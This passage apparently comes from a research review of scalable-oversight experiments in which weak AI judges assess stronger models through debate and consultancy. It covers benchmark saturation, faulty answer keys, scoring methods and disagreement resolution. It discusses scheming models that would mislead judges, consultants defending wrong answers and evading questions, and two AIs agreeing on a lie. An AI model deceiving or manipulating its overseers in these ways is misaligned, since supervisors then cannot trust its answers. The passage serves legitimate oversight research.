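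The debater solved more problems than the judge in every pair, but the gaps vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved five times as many puzzles as its judge. With 120 puzzles, each solve rate is uncertain by up to about nine percentage points either way, which is small compared with the 50-point gap. The larger Qwen judge solved nearly as many programming problems as its debater, so that pair is a poor model of people supervising a system far more capable than they are. All the large gaps are on puzzles and all the small ones are on code, so a difference in results between puzzles and code could come from the size of the gap or from the task.

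The two-answer format shrinks such gaps. Suppose a model picks the right answer whenever it can solve the problem and guesses otherwise. If it can solve a share s of the problems, it is right in s + (1 − s)/2 of cases. Solve rates of 62.5% and 12.5% become accuracies of about 81% and 56%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 25. The format always halves the gap under this assumption, so the experimenter needs more questions to detect any benefit from the AI's help.

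Solve rates are also the wrong measure for a judge who has been shown an answer, because the judge only has to check it, which is usually easier than solving the problem. In the same study, debaters that solved 60% to 74% of the problems could tell right answers from wrong ones 76% to 91% of the time. A more relevant comparison is therefore to show the critic and the judge the same problem and proposed answer, and ask each of them, before any arguments, whether the answer is right.

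Two of the five critics have little or no advantage over their judges at classifying answers. The larger gpt-oss model was slightly worse than its judge at this, although its solving rate was 8.7 points higher. Qwen3.5-35B led its judge by 13.2 points in solving but by only 0.7 points on the researchers' measure of classification. A critic that is no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers can give the judge little useful information, even if it can solve more problems.

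### When the models get nearly everything right

A benchmark is saturated when models answer almost all of it correctly, so their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation removes the cases that an experiment on judges is meant to study, because either the judge can solve every problem without advice or the proposer gives hardly any wrong answers for the judge to catch.

In the February study, two copies of GPT-5-mini both wrote correct programs in 82% of rounds on the programming tasks, so only 18% of rounds contained a wrong answer that a judge could mistakenly accept. On ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, both copies were right in 44% of rounds, which left 56% with a wrong answer. By June, *When does debate help a weak judge* listed ARC-AGI among the sets its models had saturated, along with the logic sets ZebraLogic and Knights and Knaves and the programming set HumanEval+. The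 later work used stronger models, which can make a previously useful set too easy.

Repeating the 2024 comparison with current models would probably require new questions for both of the older tasks, GPQA and GSM8K. Leading models now do well on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, according to Elasky and colleagues, and GSM8K's school problems are much easier. ARC-AGI-2 still left room for improvement in May 2026, when the best debater in the study solved 62.5% of it, but stronger models have appeared since, so anyone using it now should measure the solve rates again.

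An experimenter can avoid saturation by using weaker models, since a small model still fails at school arithmetic. But weaker models argue less well as debaters, so a poor result may reflect their weakness more than any fault in debate.

### When the answer key is wrong

The experimenter marks the judge against an answer key, and the key can be wrong. For programs, the key is usually a set of automatic tests. *BigCodeBench*, a widely used collection of 1,140 Python tasks, has an average of 5.6 tests per task. Elasky and Nakasako found that 171 of the tasks had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous specifications, which together make up to a third of the collection. The judge was 20 to 25 points more accurate on their repaired version, BigCodeBench+. Correcting the questions and the marking therefore made about as much difference as the biggest advantage of debate over consultancy in the reading-comprehension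 experiments, which was 22 points.

One of the faulty tasks specifies a series of values for a range of dates, including both the first and last dates. A range from 1 to 10 January should therefore give ten values, but the test accepts only nine. Two debaters wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted both, and the test marked all of them wrong. Another task gives the program three files whose cleaned-up names are all "txt", and the test requires three files with that name in one folder, which no file system allows. In a third, the test file leaves out a constant that the program needs, so every program that follows the specification crashes.

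Elasky and colleagues describe a later, broader audit that flagged 646 of the 1,140 tasks. It found 552 ambiguous specifications, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests so weak that a trivial program could pass them. Some tasks had several faults, and about a quarter of the faults were too minor to affect a verdict. The researchers eventually revised 768 tasks and excluded four. Language models did most of the flagging, and the difference between 208 and 552 ambiguous specifications suggests that the count depends heavily on how strictly one reads them. Many of the faults are clearly real, though, because the audit independently found nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly.

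Label errors do more damage as a benchmark approaches saturation. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 problems and faulty tests reject 3% of its correct answers. If it solves 600, the tests reject 18 correct answers along with the 400 wrong ones. If it solves 950, they reject about 28 correct answers and only 50 wrong ones. More than a third of the answers marked wrong are then correct, and a judge who accepts them is scored as wrong.

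Elasky and colleagues argue that these faults hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by pointing to a faulty test instead of a faulty program. This is plausible, but the evidence is unclear. They use this argument to explain why debate made judges accept so many wrong programs in the February study, and say those experiments used an unrepaired version of BigCodeBench. According to the February account, the experiments used BigCodeBench+. If that is correct, the faults in the original tasks can't be the whole explanation.

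Ready-made answers can also be unreliable labels. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates that their strongest judge got wrong on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the debater arguing for the answer labelled wrong had found a reading that supported it.

In mathematics, the answer key usually contains only the final answer, while the judge reads an argument that can be flawed even when its answer is right. In a pilot debate that Elasky and colleagues describe, the proposer found the right maximum for a problem about sequences, but the critic accepted the central step without proving it. A judge who rejected that argument would have had a good reason but would have been marked wrong against the key. Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the May paper because of this. The June post added three sets of competition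 problems, after the team had corrected many of the labels in one of them. Correcting labels fixes wrong final answers but doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

### A checklist for reading or designing an experiment

- Can every answer shown to the judge be wrong? If not, the experiment can't measure whether the judge would reject them all.
- Did the experimenter randomise the order of ready-made answers, or use the same written answers in debate and consultancy?
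- How do the AI and the judge score alone, both at solving the problems and at checking proposed answers?
- How many wrong answers does the test contain? A high solve rate may leave only a few dozen.
- Has anyone checked the answer key by hand, starting with cases where capable models agree with each other and disagree with the key?
- Are there enough questions? With 128, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task, an accuracy of 75% is uncertain by about 7.5 points either way.

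## Who picks the side to argue, and how to score the judge

A judge who believes whatever a consultant argues scores 50% in every subject under assigned consultancy, where a coin toss decides which answer the consultant defends. When the consultant chooses the answer instead, this judge is right as often as the consultant is. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, the consultant was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the answer it preferred was right on 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed questions (those with no source text to quote, including the mathematics, coding and logic tasks) and 71% of the questions with images.

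The choice of baseline can therefore determine whether debate beats consultancy. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time in debates on closed questions. Compared with consultancy under the credulous judge, debate scores 25 points higher if a coin flip decides the consultant's side and 9 points lower if the consultant chooses it. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat assigned consultancy on all their tasks, but they note that assigned consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

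### Letting the consultant choose

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues for a stronger baseline. He considers an AI that knows more than its judge and may be scheming, meaning it would mislead the judge if doing so served its own aims. In training, the AI picks an answer and argues for it, and its reward is the probability the judge gives that the answer is right. After training, the AI's answer is final and the judge is no longer involved.

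Roger argues that the reward restrains a possible schemer even when it chooses which answer to argue for. Suppose the judge would give the right answer a probability of 80% after hearing the best argument for it, and the wrong answer 60% after hearing the best argument for that. The AI gets more reward by arguing for the right answer, whatever its aims, so training pushes it to do so. Open consultancy gives the right answer whenever the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case against it and the AI predicts this correctly.

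Assigned consultancy needs a better-calibrated judge. In the same example, a judge who accepts any answer rated above 50% accepts both the right answer and the wrong one, and so scores 50%. To do better, the judge would have to know that 60% is low for a right answer. In open consultancy the judge doesn't need to know this, because the AI compares the two arguments before making one of them.

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate if judges are erratic. Suppose how convincing the judge finds an argument is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for the right answer or −0.1 for the wrong one. In a debate, the judge compares one draw for each answer, and the right answer wins only about 56% of the time. An open consultant can't predict the noise in these draws, so its best policy is always to argue for the right answer, which is slightly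 more convincing on average. It can learn this policy because training averages out the noise over many questions, which a single debate can't do.

Open consultancy has a second advantage, which applies to mathematics. Some statements can be settled only by a long calculation whose result is hard to guess. An AI with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, since half the time the result will contradict the answer it has to defend. An open consultant can calculate first and then argue for the result. Roger gave a 50% chance that a consultant trained this way would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

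Open consultancy is also closer to current practice. In ordinary RLHF, the model chooses what to say and is rewarded if the reward model scores it highly. For questions that call for a justification, the score depends mostly on how convincing the response is to the reward model. One difference is that the reward model may have learned the correct answers to many of the questions, which wouldn't be possible for questions nobody can answer yet.

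### Why experimenters toss a coin

One of the researchers who had used the 50/50 assignment defended it in a reply to Roger's post. The researchers wanted to measure how much a judge learns from each form of supervision, and never meant assigned consultancy as a practical way to get answers. If people already know that a model is right 90% of the time, they can score 90% by deferring to it without any supervision, which leaves little room to tell a good form of supervision from a bad one.

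The coin toss removes the information in the AI's choice of answer and leaves only the information in its argument. Assigned consultancy therefore models an adviser who may be wrong or dishonest about half the time. This is a reasonable test if the worry is that future models' choices will be untrustworthy, but it isn't quite the worst case. A strategic liar would lie only on questions where the judge can't catch it, whereas a coin toss also makes the consultant defend wrong answers that are easy to refute.

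The same researcher pointed out that debate doesn't have to use assigned answers either. If the model is rewarded for winning debates, training will also shape which answer it puts forward, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate. Roger agreed, and accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to get debate to work. He still objected to using it in papers that ask how best to use an untrusted expert, which he said should compare debate with the best available alternative.

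Akbir Khan, lead author of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, instead disputed Roger's premise that a true answer is easier to argue for. This may hold only in debate. Khan says he can write a plausible argument that √3 is rational and another that it's irrational, and a judge who reads just one of them may accept it. When the judge reads both, only one can win, and comparing them exposes the bad one. Roger's noisy-judge example leaves this out because he assumes that placing two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing each is.

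Khan's objection matters most where an expert can spot errors that a judge can't, as in mathematics and code. If the wrong answer is more convincing, training pushes an open consultant towards it every time, and assigning the side by coin toss would work better. Roger conceded that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, largely because arguments interact. He also changed his claim that open consultancy is "always" better than assigned consultancy to "usually". He still thinks only experiments can show for which tasks the interaction matters.

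### What judges did when consultants chose

Kenton and colleagues ran the first comparison of open consultancy with open debate across many subjects, reusing the conversations from the assigned version. That version had produced two consultancies for each question, one arguing for each answer. For open consultancy, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro the question directly and kept the consultancy in which it had argued for the answer it now gave. For open debate, they kept the existing debates and called the debater whose answer matched Gemini's direct answer the "protagonist".

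In open consultancy, the judge was about as likely to accept the consultant's answer when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, the judge accepted the protagonist's answer less often. Accuracy fell a little when that answer was right and rose a lot when it was wrong. This imbalance is the best evidence in the comparison that the second debater was useful, because a judge that simply rejected more answers at random would have lost as much accuracy on the right answers as it gained on the wrong ones.

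Even so, debate didn't raise overall accuracy. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on extractive questions, and the weaker judges were also more accurate with it on closed questions. The strongest judge did about equally well with debate and open consultancy on closed and image questions. Because the consultant is usually right, a small loss in accuracy on the many questions it gets right can cancel a large gain on the few it gets wrong.

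The filtering limits what one can conclude. Nobody told the judges that the consultant had chosen its answer, so they had no reason to trust it more than in the assigned version. Roger's argument also depends on the consultant being trained to convince the judge, and this one wasn't. The sample of wrong choices is small, at about 46 extractive questions, 102 closed ones and 37 with images, with 128 questions per task. These questions are also harder than average, which is how Kenton and colleagues explain why judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy.

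Kenton and colleagues replaced two of the plots in July 2024 after a comment by Roger prompted them to look for bugs, mainly because judges had been more accurate in open consultancy than first reported. Roger wasn't surprised that judges missed the consultant's honest mistakes. He sees open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and doesn't expect it to catch the model's errors. He most wants an experiment that trains a consultant to be as convincing as possible and tests whether it learns to argue for answers it thinks are wrong because they're easier to defend.

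### A score that agreement can't buy

Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own answer, as their main baseline because it lacks a critic but doesn't force the AI to defend an answer it rejects. Accuracy rewards a judge for agreeing with such a consultant. They scored judges by macro-F1 instead, because the share of right answers varied between their tests and consultancy made judges more inclined to agree.

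To see how the scores differ, suppose there are 100 answers, of which 84 are right, as in the closed questions above. One judge accepts all 100. Another checks each answer, accepting 80% of the right ones and rejecting 60% of the wrong ones. The checking judge's expected counts are as follows.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (84) | a = 67.2 | b = 16.8 |
| Wrong answers (16) | c = 6.4 | d = 9.6 |

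The scores use these four counts:

accuracy = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

false positive rate = c / (c + d)

F1 on right answers = 2a / (2a + b + c)

F1 on wrong answers = 2d / (2d + b + c)

macro-F1 = the average of the two F1 scores

MCC = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The F1 score on wrong answers is high only if the judge rejects most of the wrong answers and most of the answers it rejects are wrong. The F1 score on right answers works the same way for acceptances. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

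| Score | Accepts everything | Checks imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 76.8% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 40% |
| F1 on right answers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| F1 on wrong answers | 0 | 0.45 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.33 |

The judge who checks scores lower on accuracy than the judge who never checks, but higher on macro-F1. (MCC is 0/0 for a judge who accepts everything, which statisticians usually count as 0.) The checking judge would also score higher, 70% to 50%, on the average of accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong answers. Assigned consultancy gives this same average. So macro-F1 and the coin toss both stop a judge from scoring well by agreeing, but with macro-F1 the AI can keep its own answers.

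If the verdicts are used as training rewards, accepting a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one. Elasky and colleagues explain that a false positive teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward from a good answer. In the example, 16% of the credulous judge's rewards go to wrong answers, compared with about 9% of the checking judge's. The credulous judge also rewards every answer equally, so the model gains nothing by being right. The checking judge rewards 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

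On that last measure alone, the two errors are equally bad, since ten more percentage points of either would narrow the gap between 80% and 40% by ten. But they affect training differently. The model moves towards whichever wrong answers the judge accepts, so a false positive rate that starts at 40% can climb during training. Rejecting right answers mostly slows learning, if the rejections are random. If a judge consistently rejects programs that are correct but unusual, however, training will teach the model to stop writing them.

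Macro-F1 treats both kinds of error alike, so an experiment meant to inform training should report the false positive rate too. Macro-F1 and MCC also depend on how many of the answers are right. If only 50 of the 100 answers were right, the checking judge's macro-F1 would be 0.70 instead of 0.65, and its MCC would be 0.41 instead of 0.33, although it judges no better. Both scores can be used to compare debate with consultancy on the same answers, but a difference between two studies may only reflect how often their AIs were right.

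### A second opinion without a debate

In debate, unlike single consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the two sides answer each other. Double consultancy separates these two effects because the judge still hears both sides, but the consultants never reply to each other. Training may also widen the gap between debate and consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately when the models had trained to win debates, but not when they had trained as consultants to persuade a judge without an opponent.

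A second consultant also makes the comparison with debate fairer. Debate runs two AIs instead of one, so the extra computation might explain a gain. Elasky and colleagues included a second independent consultant in preliminary tests to match the computation spent on generating answers.

Their main comparison adds help for the judge in stages:

- The judge solves the problem alone.
- The judge sees the AI's answer and nothing else.
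- The judge also reads the AI's defence of its answer.
- The judge also hears from a critic.

Showing the judge only the problem and the answer is closest to plain RLAIF, in which one model provides the rewards for training another. This baseline is important for code and mathematics, where a judge can often test an answer without any argument. If the AI's defence of its answer makes the judge too trusting, debate could beat consultancy just by correcting that excess trust, and would then be no better than this baseline.

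### Does the truth pay better than a lie?

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) objects to both versions of consultancy as a baseline. If a coin toss picks the consultant's side, a win for debate shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. If the consultant picks its own side, as in open consultancy, the result depends on how honest today's models are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, so a judge who always believed it would score over 90% while providing no oversight.

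They propose to score the procedure by what it pays the AI. The judge hears an AI argue for the right answer, and in a separate run hears it argue for the wrong one. Each time, the judge states the probability of the answer the AI is defending. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p(right) − log p(wrong),

where p(right) is the judge's probability for the right answer when the AI argues for it, and p(wrong) is the probability for the wrong answer when the AI argues for that. With the earlier figures of 80% and 60%, ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. For a judge who always believes the AI it is log 1 − log 1 = 0, however often the AI happens to be right. A positive ASD is also what Roger's argument requires, since it means that an AI seeking the judge's approval should choose the truth.

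The score doesn't require any assumption about how often the AI lies, and it works for procedures other than debate and consultancy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 GSM8K problems, with GPT-4o-mini judging arguments from stronger Anthropic and DeepSeek models, some of which could use a calculator that the judge lacked. For these results, they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which puts ASD on a scale from −2 to 2.

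| Procedure | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One AI argues, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate leads consultancy by at least 1.0 and the unaided judge by less than 0.2. Reporting only the comparison with consultancy would have made debate look like a large improvement on these problems, even though the judge could do nearly as well without help.

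Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning the consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate, because a single AI arguing without questions did far better. The instructions may explain part of the difference. The researchers told the consultants that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, and that their sole goal was to convince the judge. The AIs that argued without questions received the debaters' instructions instead. Those didn't give them permission to ignore correctness, and told them to expect an opponent, although there was none. A cleaner test would keep the instructions the same and change only whether the judge may ask questions.

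One limit of ASD is that it relies on models that argue for a wrong answer because a prompt tells them to, and such a model may lie less skilfully than one with its own reasons to lie. ASD is also an average, so a procedure could score well overall and still reward lies on a few questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the worst cases as well, because even one piece of vulnerable code that gets past a judge could cause serious harm.

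### Consultants who settle the question themselves

The newest alternative, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has two AIs cooperate instead of compete. They first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step where their arguments diverge. Each then reconsiders how confident it is, and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives a final answer.

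Suppose two AIs disagree about the yield of a reaction because one wrongly assumed that a particular reagent runs out first. In a debate, that AI has to keep defending its figure. Under disagreement resolution, it can recalculate how much of the reagent there is and change its answer, and the judge never has to follow the chemistry.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA and two similar sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept only questions on which the two consultants disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In their version of double consultancy, each consultant defended its own answer over five turns without seeing the other's argument. The figures below are average accuracies.

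| Procedure | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger consultant's first answer | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise the 12.9-point lead over debate, but double consultancy also beat debate in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, question set and consultant pair. Debate did no better than a coin toss, which would score 50% because one of the two answers is always right. Letting the AIs respond to each other while holding them to their answers seems to have confused these judges. But both judges are very weak. With the first pair of consultants, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges by 6.3 points on average, while stronger judges did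 about three points better with debate.

Collaboration beat double consultancy with one pair of consultants and lost to it with the other, so its advantage depends heavily on the models used. GPT-4o often changed its answer, in both directions. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 often reached the right answer within a turn or two, and they are the only pair for which the procedure beat taking the stronger consultant's first answer.

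The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Its accuracy is therefore close to how often the consultants settle on the correct answer, and it would have accepted a wrong answer just as readily. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason reliably, and they warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer. The method may be a good way to get answers from consultants that can be trusted, but it gives no protection against two that agree on a lie.

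## The nine-task comparison with two answers given in advance

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reported the first broad test of debate on questions with no hidden text. When the researchers assigned the sides, debate beat consultancy on a pool of mathematics, coding, logic, science and general-knowledge questions, as it had on reading comprehension. But on the same pool, judges did about as well with no advice as with debate, and two of the four judges did better with no advice.

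The models in the study date from 2023 and early 2024, and their developers have long since replaced them. The results show how the procedures compared for the judges and debaters of that time, but not how accurate a current judge would be.

### Nine tasks and four judges

| Type | Tasks | What the AIs see and the judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY, BoolQ, GPQA-extractive | An article, or an expert's explanation |
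| Closed | MMLU, GSM8KQA, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, GPQA | Nothing |
| Images | MMMU | Nothing |

BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. Models can already answer many of them without the article, so hiding it handicaps the judge less than hiding the story does in QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each task, giving 384 extractive questions, 640 closed ones and 128 with images. Running them through every combination of judge, procedure and setting took about 5 million model calls.

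Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the only judge that could read images. Gemma 7B was the least accurate judge, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were roughly level, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate.

A debate ran for three rounds. In each round, the debaters each wrote up to 150 words without seeing what the other was writing. For every speech, the debater produced four drafts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer without writing any reasoning. In consultancy, the judge asked the consultant a question between speeches.

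One of the published consultancies, from TruthfulQA, asks when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the consultant has to defend a wrong answer, 1996. The judge asks which program won and against whom. The consultant eventually names a program, Handtalk, but never a player, and when the judge presses for one, it replies that detailed records from the period are hard to find. The judge decides against the consultant, and could do so without knowing anything about Go because the evasion is plain from the transcript.

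Debate and consultancy differed in more than the number of advisers. The 150-word limit applied to every speaker, so a debate judge could read 900 words of argument and a consultancy judge only 450. Khan and colleagues had avoided this by doubling the consultants' limit. The paper also describes choosing each speech from four drafts, but only for debate. The consultants' instructions, unlike the debaters', said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". Later checks suggest that the extra drafts and words mattered little, since debates with one draft per speech, or with a single round, gave about the same accuracy. There was no such check on the instructions, which may have made the consultants readier to mislead than the debaters and so exaggerated debate's lead.

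### With two advisers, with one and with none

On the closed tasks, judges were more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy. Until then QuALITY was the only dataset on which AI debaters had shown this advantage. The comparison with direct answering depends on the judge and on whether there is a hidden text:

| Judge | Extractive: debate against direct answering | Closed: debate against direct answering |
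|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

(For extractive tasks, direct answering here means answering without the article.)

The last row is the most informative because the judge and the debaters are the same model. Debate raised the judge's accuracy when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, but lowered it when everyone had the same material. For this model, debate passed on information but did not improve the judge's own reasoning. Even on extractive tasks the gain was partial, since every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article itself.

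The closed results for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro also put the win over consultancy in a different light. Both judges did best alone, worse with two debaters, and worse still with one consultant. So part of debate's lead on these tasks is damage avoided. To see how advice can do damage, take a judge that is right 80% of the time alone. Suppose it is right 95% of the time after hearing a consultant with the right answer and 45% of the time after hearing one with the wrong answer. Its consultancy score is the average, 70%. A debate that left the judge exactly as good as it was alone would then show a ten-point advantage over consultancy. (These percentages are invented.)

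Kenton and colleagues think only two of the judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, provide much evidence about supervising a stronger model, and they interpret those two judges' results as a small benefit or none. They suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn anything from the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Setting aside Gemini 1.5 Pro is reasonable, and one could have decided to do so before seeing any data. The case for setting aside Gemma 7B is weaker, though the extractive results support it, since Gemma 7B gained nothing from those debates despite the useful quotations in them. But a supervisor of very capable AI could be in Gemma 7B's position and would have no easy way of knowing.

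In the closed pool, 256 of the 640 questions come from GSM8KQA (mathematics and coding) and PrOntoQA (logic). The other 384 come from MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, which depend much more on factual knowledge. The p-values apply to the whole pool, so they don't establish that debate helped GPT-3.5 with mathematics or that it failed to help Gemini 1.0 Pro with logic.

### The earlier test with GPT-4

The result for Gemini 1.5 Pro matches side experiments by Khan and colleagues, in which GPT-4 both debated and judged. Debate did worse than ordinary prompting on nine of ten benchmarks, all but TruthfulQA. Their baseline was harder to beat than a single direct answer because it took the best result from four ways of prompting one model, including showing it five worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on these benchmarks unaided, so the team also tried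 GPQA, where it scored below 40%, to see whether debate would do better on questions the judge found hard. They reported informally that debate didn't help there either, because the debaters knew too little to build a persuasive case.

This earlier work included one judge weaker than the debaters, Claude 2, which also gained nothing, although Kenton and colleagues describe the work as covering only judges equal to the debaters. Together, the two papers tested three judges that were weaker than the debaters but not hopelessly weak. One of them, GPT-3.5, gained significantly over direct answering.

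### How small a difference could the study detect?

A judge's accuracy on a sample of n questions has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the true accuracy. The margin is widest at p = 50%. With the 128 questions of one task it is 8.7 points either way, and with all 640 closed questions it is 3.9 points. The model-judged gap between debate and consultancy on QuALITY was 22 points, so a single task could easily have revealed an effect of that size. An effect of three or four points would be lost in the noise.

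The margin for a difference between two procedures is wider still if one treats them as separate samples. But every judge answered the same questions under each procedure, and a paired test takes advantage of this. Suppose a judge's verdicts on the 640 closed questions came out as follows (the counts are invented):

| | Right with debate | Wrong with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 450 | 30 |
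| Wrong alone | 50 | 110 |

The judge is right 75.0% of the time alone and 78.1% of the time with debate, a gain of 3.1 points. If these scores came from two separate samples of 640 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. But most of that error comes from whether a sample happens to contain easy or hard questions, which affects both scores equally here. A paired test avoids this by using only the 80 questions on which debate changed the outcome, from wrong to right on 50 and from right to wrong on 30. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. For the same gain, the evidence is stronger when the two procedures agree more often. If debate had changed 210 outcomes, 115 for the better and 95 for the worse, the gain would still be 3.1 points but the p-value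 would be about 0.19.

Kenton and colleagues used a permutation test, which applies the same idea by simulation. A computer randomly swaps the labels "debate" and "direct answering" on each question's two results, then recalculates the difference in accuracy. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the p-value is the share of repeats that give a difference at least as large as the real one. In most of their experiments, they also ran each question twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Their error bars use the average of the two runs, which removes a little more noise.

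Even with pairing, a single task has too few questions to reliably detect a modest benefit. Suppose debate again changes the outcome on one question in eight, or 16 of the 128 in GSM8KQA. It would have to do better than consultancy on at least 13 of those 16 to reach significance at the 5% level, a gain of about 8 points. A real benefit of 5 points in mathematics or logic would usually go undetected, so the lack of a significant result on any one of these tasks would be only weak evidence against a benefit.

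GPT-3.5's p-value of 0.037 is also somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because it is one of four, one for each judge. If debate made no difference to any of the judges and the four tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy is better supported, because it was significant on both the extractive and the closed tasks. The image task is less clear, because the paper's main text calls consultancy significantly worse there, but its appendix says the difference from debate has no low p-value.

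### What changed when the set-up changed

The researchers varied the set-up one setting at a time to see whether the results depended on it.

| Setting | Values compared | Effect on the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 3 or 1 | Not significant |
| Drafts per speech | 4 or 1 | No substantial change |
| Worked examples shown to the judge | 0 or 6 | No significant improvement |
| Judge's reasoning | Answer only, or reasons first | None, or lower accuracy |
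| Order of speeches | At the same time, or in turn | Not significant |
| Order of answers | One random order, or both | Not significant |

The result for rounds matters most for the theory. In a one-round debate the speeches are simultaneous, so neither debater can answer the other and the judge reads two independent cases. Accuracy was no different after three rounds, so most of debate's lead over consultancy probably comes from hearing both sides, and little of it from rebuttal. The comparison with double consultancy on reading comprehension supports the same conclusion. In theory, debate's advantage comes from narrowing a dispute over several exchanges, but there may be nothing to narrow in 150 words about a school arithmetic problem. Kenton and colleagues consider the result a mildly negative sign and suggest that trained debaters might learn to use the extra rounds better.

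The number of rounds made no significant difference in consultancy either, even though the judge cannot ask questions in a one-round consultancy. In the later benchmark, consultants who took questions scored far worse than a single AI arguing without them. If the questioning itself were harmful, three-round consultancy should have been noticeably worse than one-round consultancy here. The different instructions in that benchmark seem the likelier cause, although it used another measure and other models.

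Khan and colleagues had seen clearer effects from the number of rounds on QuALITY. Their weaker judges became less accurate as debates went on, and model judges did best after one or two rounds. Consultancy improved with more rounds. The team thought this was because questioning made the judge less deferential.

Choosing among drafts is a substitute for training, and it had made debates more accurate on QuALITY. Its failure in the nine-task study is another mildly negative sign in the paper's assessment, but the two studies chose drafts differently. Khan and colleagues chose from up to 32 drafts, using the same model as the judge. When they used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to choose, the judge's accuracy improved less. In the nine-task study, Gemini 1.5 Pro always chose the draft, and it may have rated arguments differently from the weaker judges. Four drafts from one model may also be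 too similar for the choice to matter.

Asking the judge to reason before answering surprisingly had no effect or did harm, although it is a standard way to improve a model's answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge disregards the stronger models' better reasoning when it works through the question itself. With six worked examples in the prompt, Gemma 7B stopped giving valid verdicts on debates in three tasks, including GSM8KQA, probably because the text had become too long for it. Khan and colleagues had found that two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on QuALITY by about six points, while GPT-3.5 got worse with each added example. Whether examples help seems to depend on how well the judge handles long prompts.

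### Stronger debaters

For debate to work as a training method, judges should become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive. To test this without training any models, Kenton and colleagues matched five debaters of different strength against each other: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro choosing among four drafts. Each debater wrote only an opening speech. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged 512 of these matches, drawn equally from the datasets.

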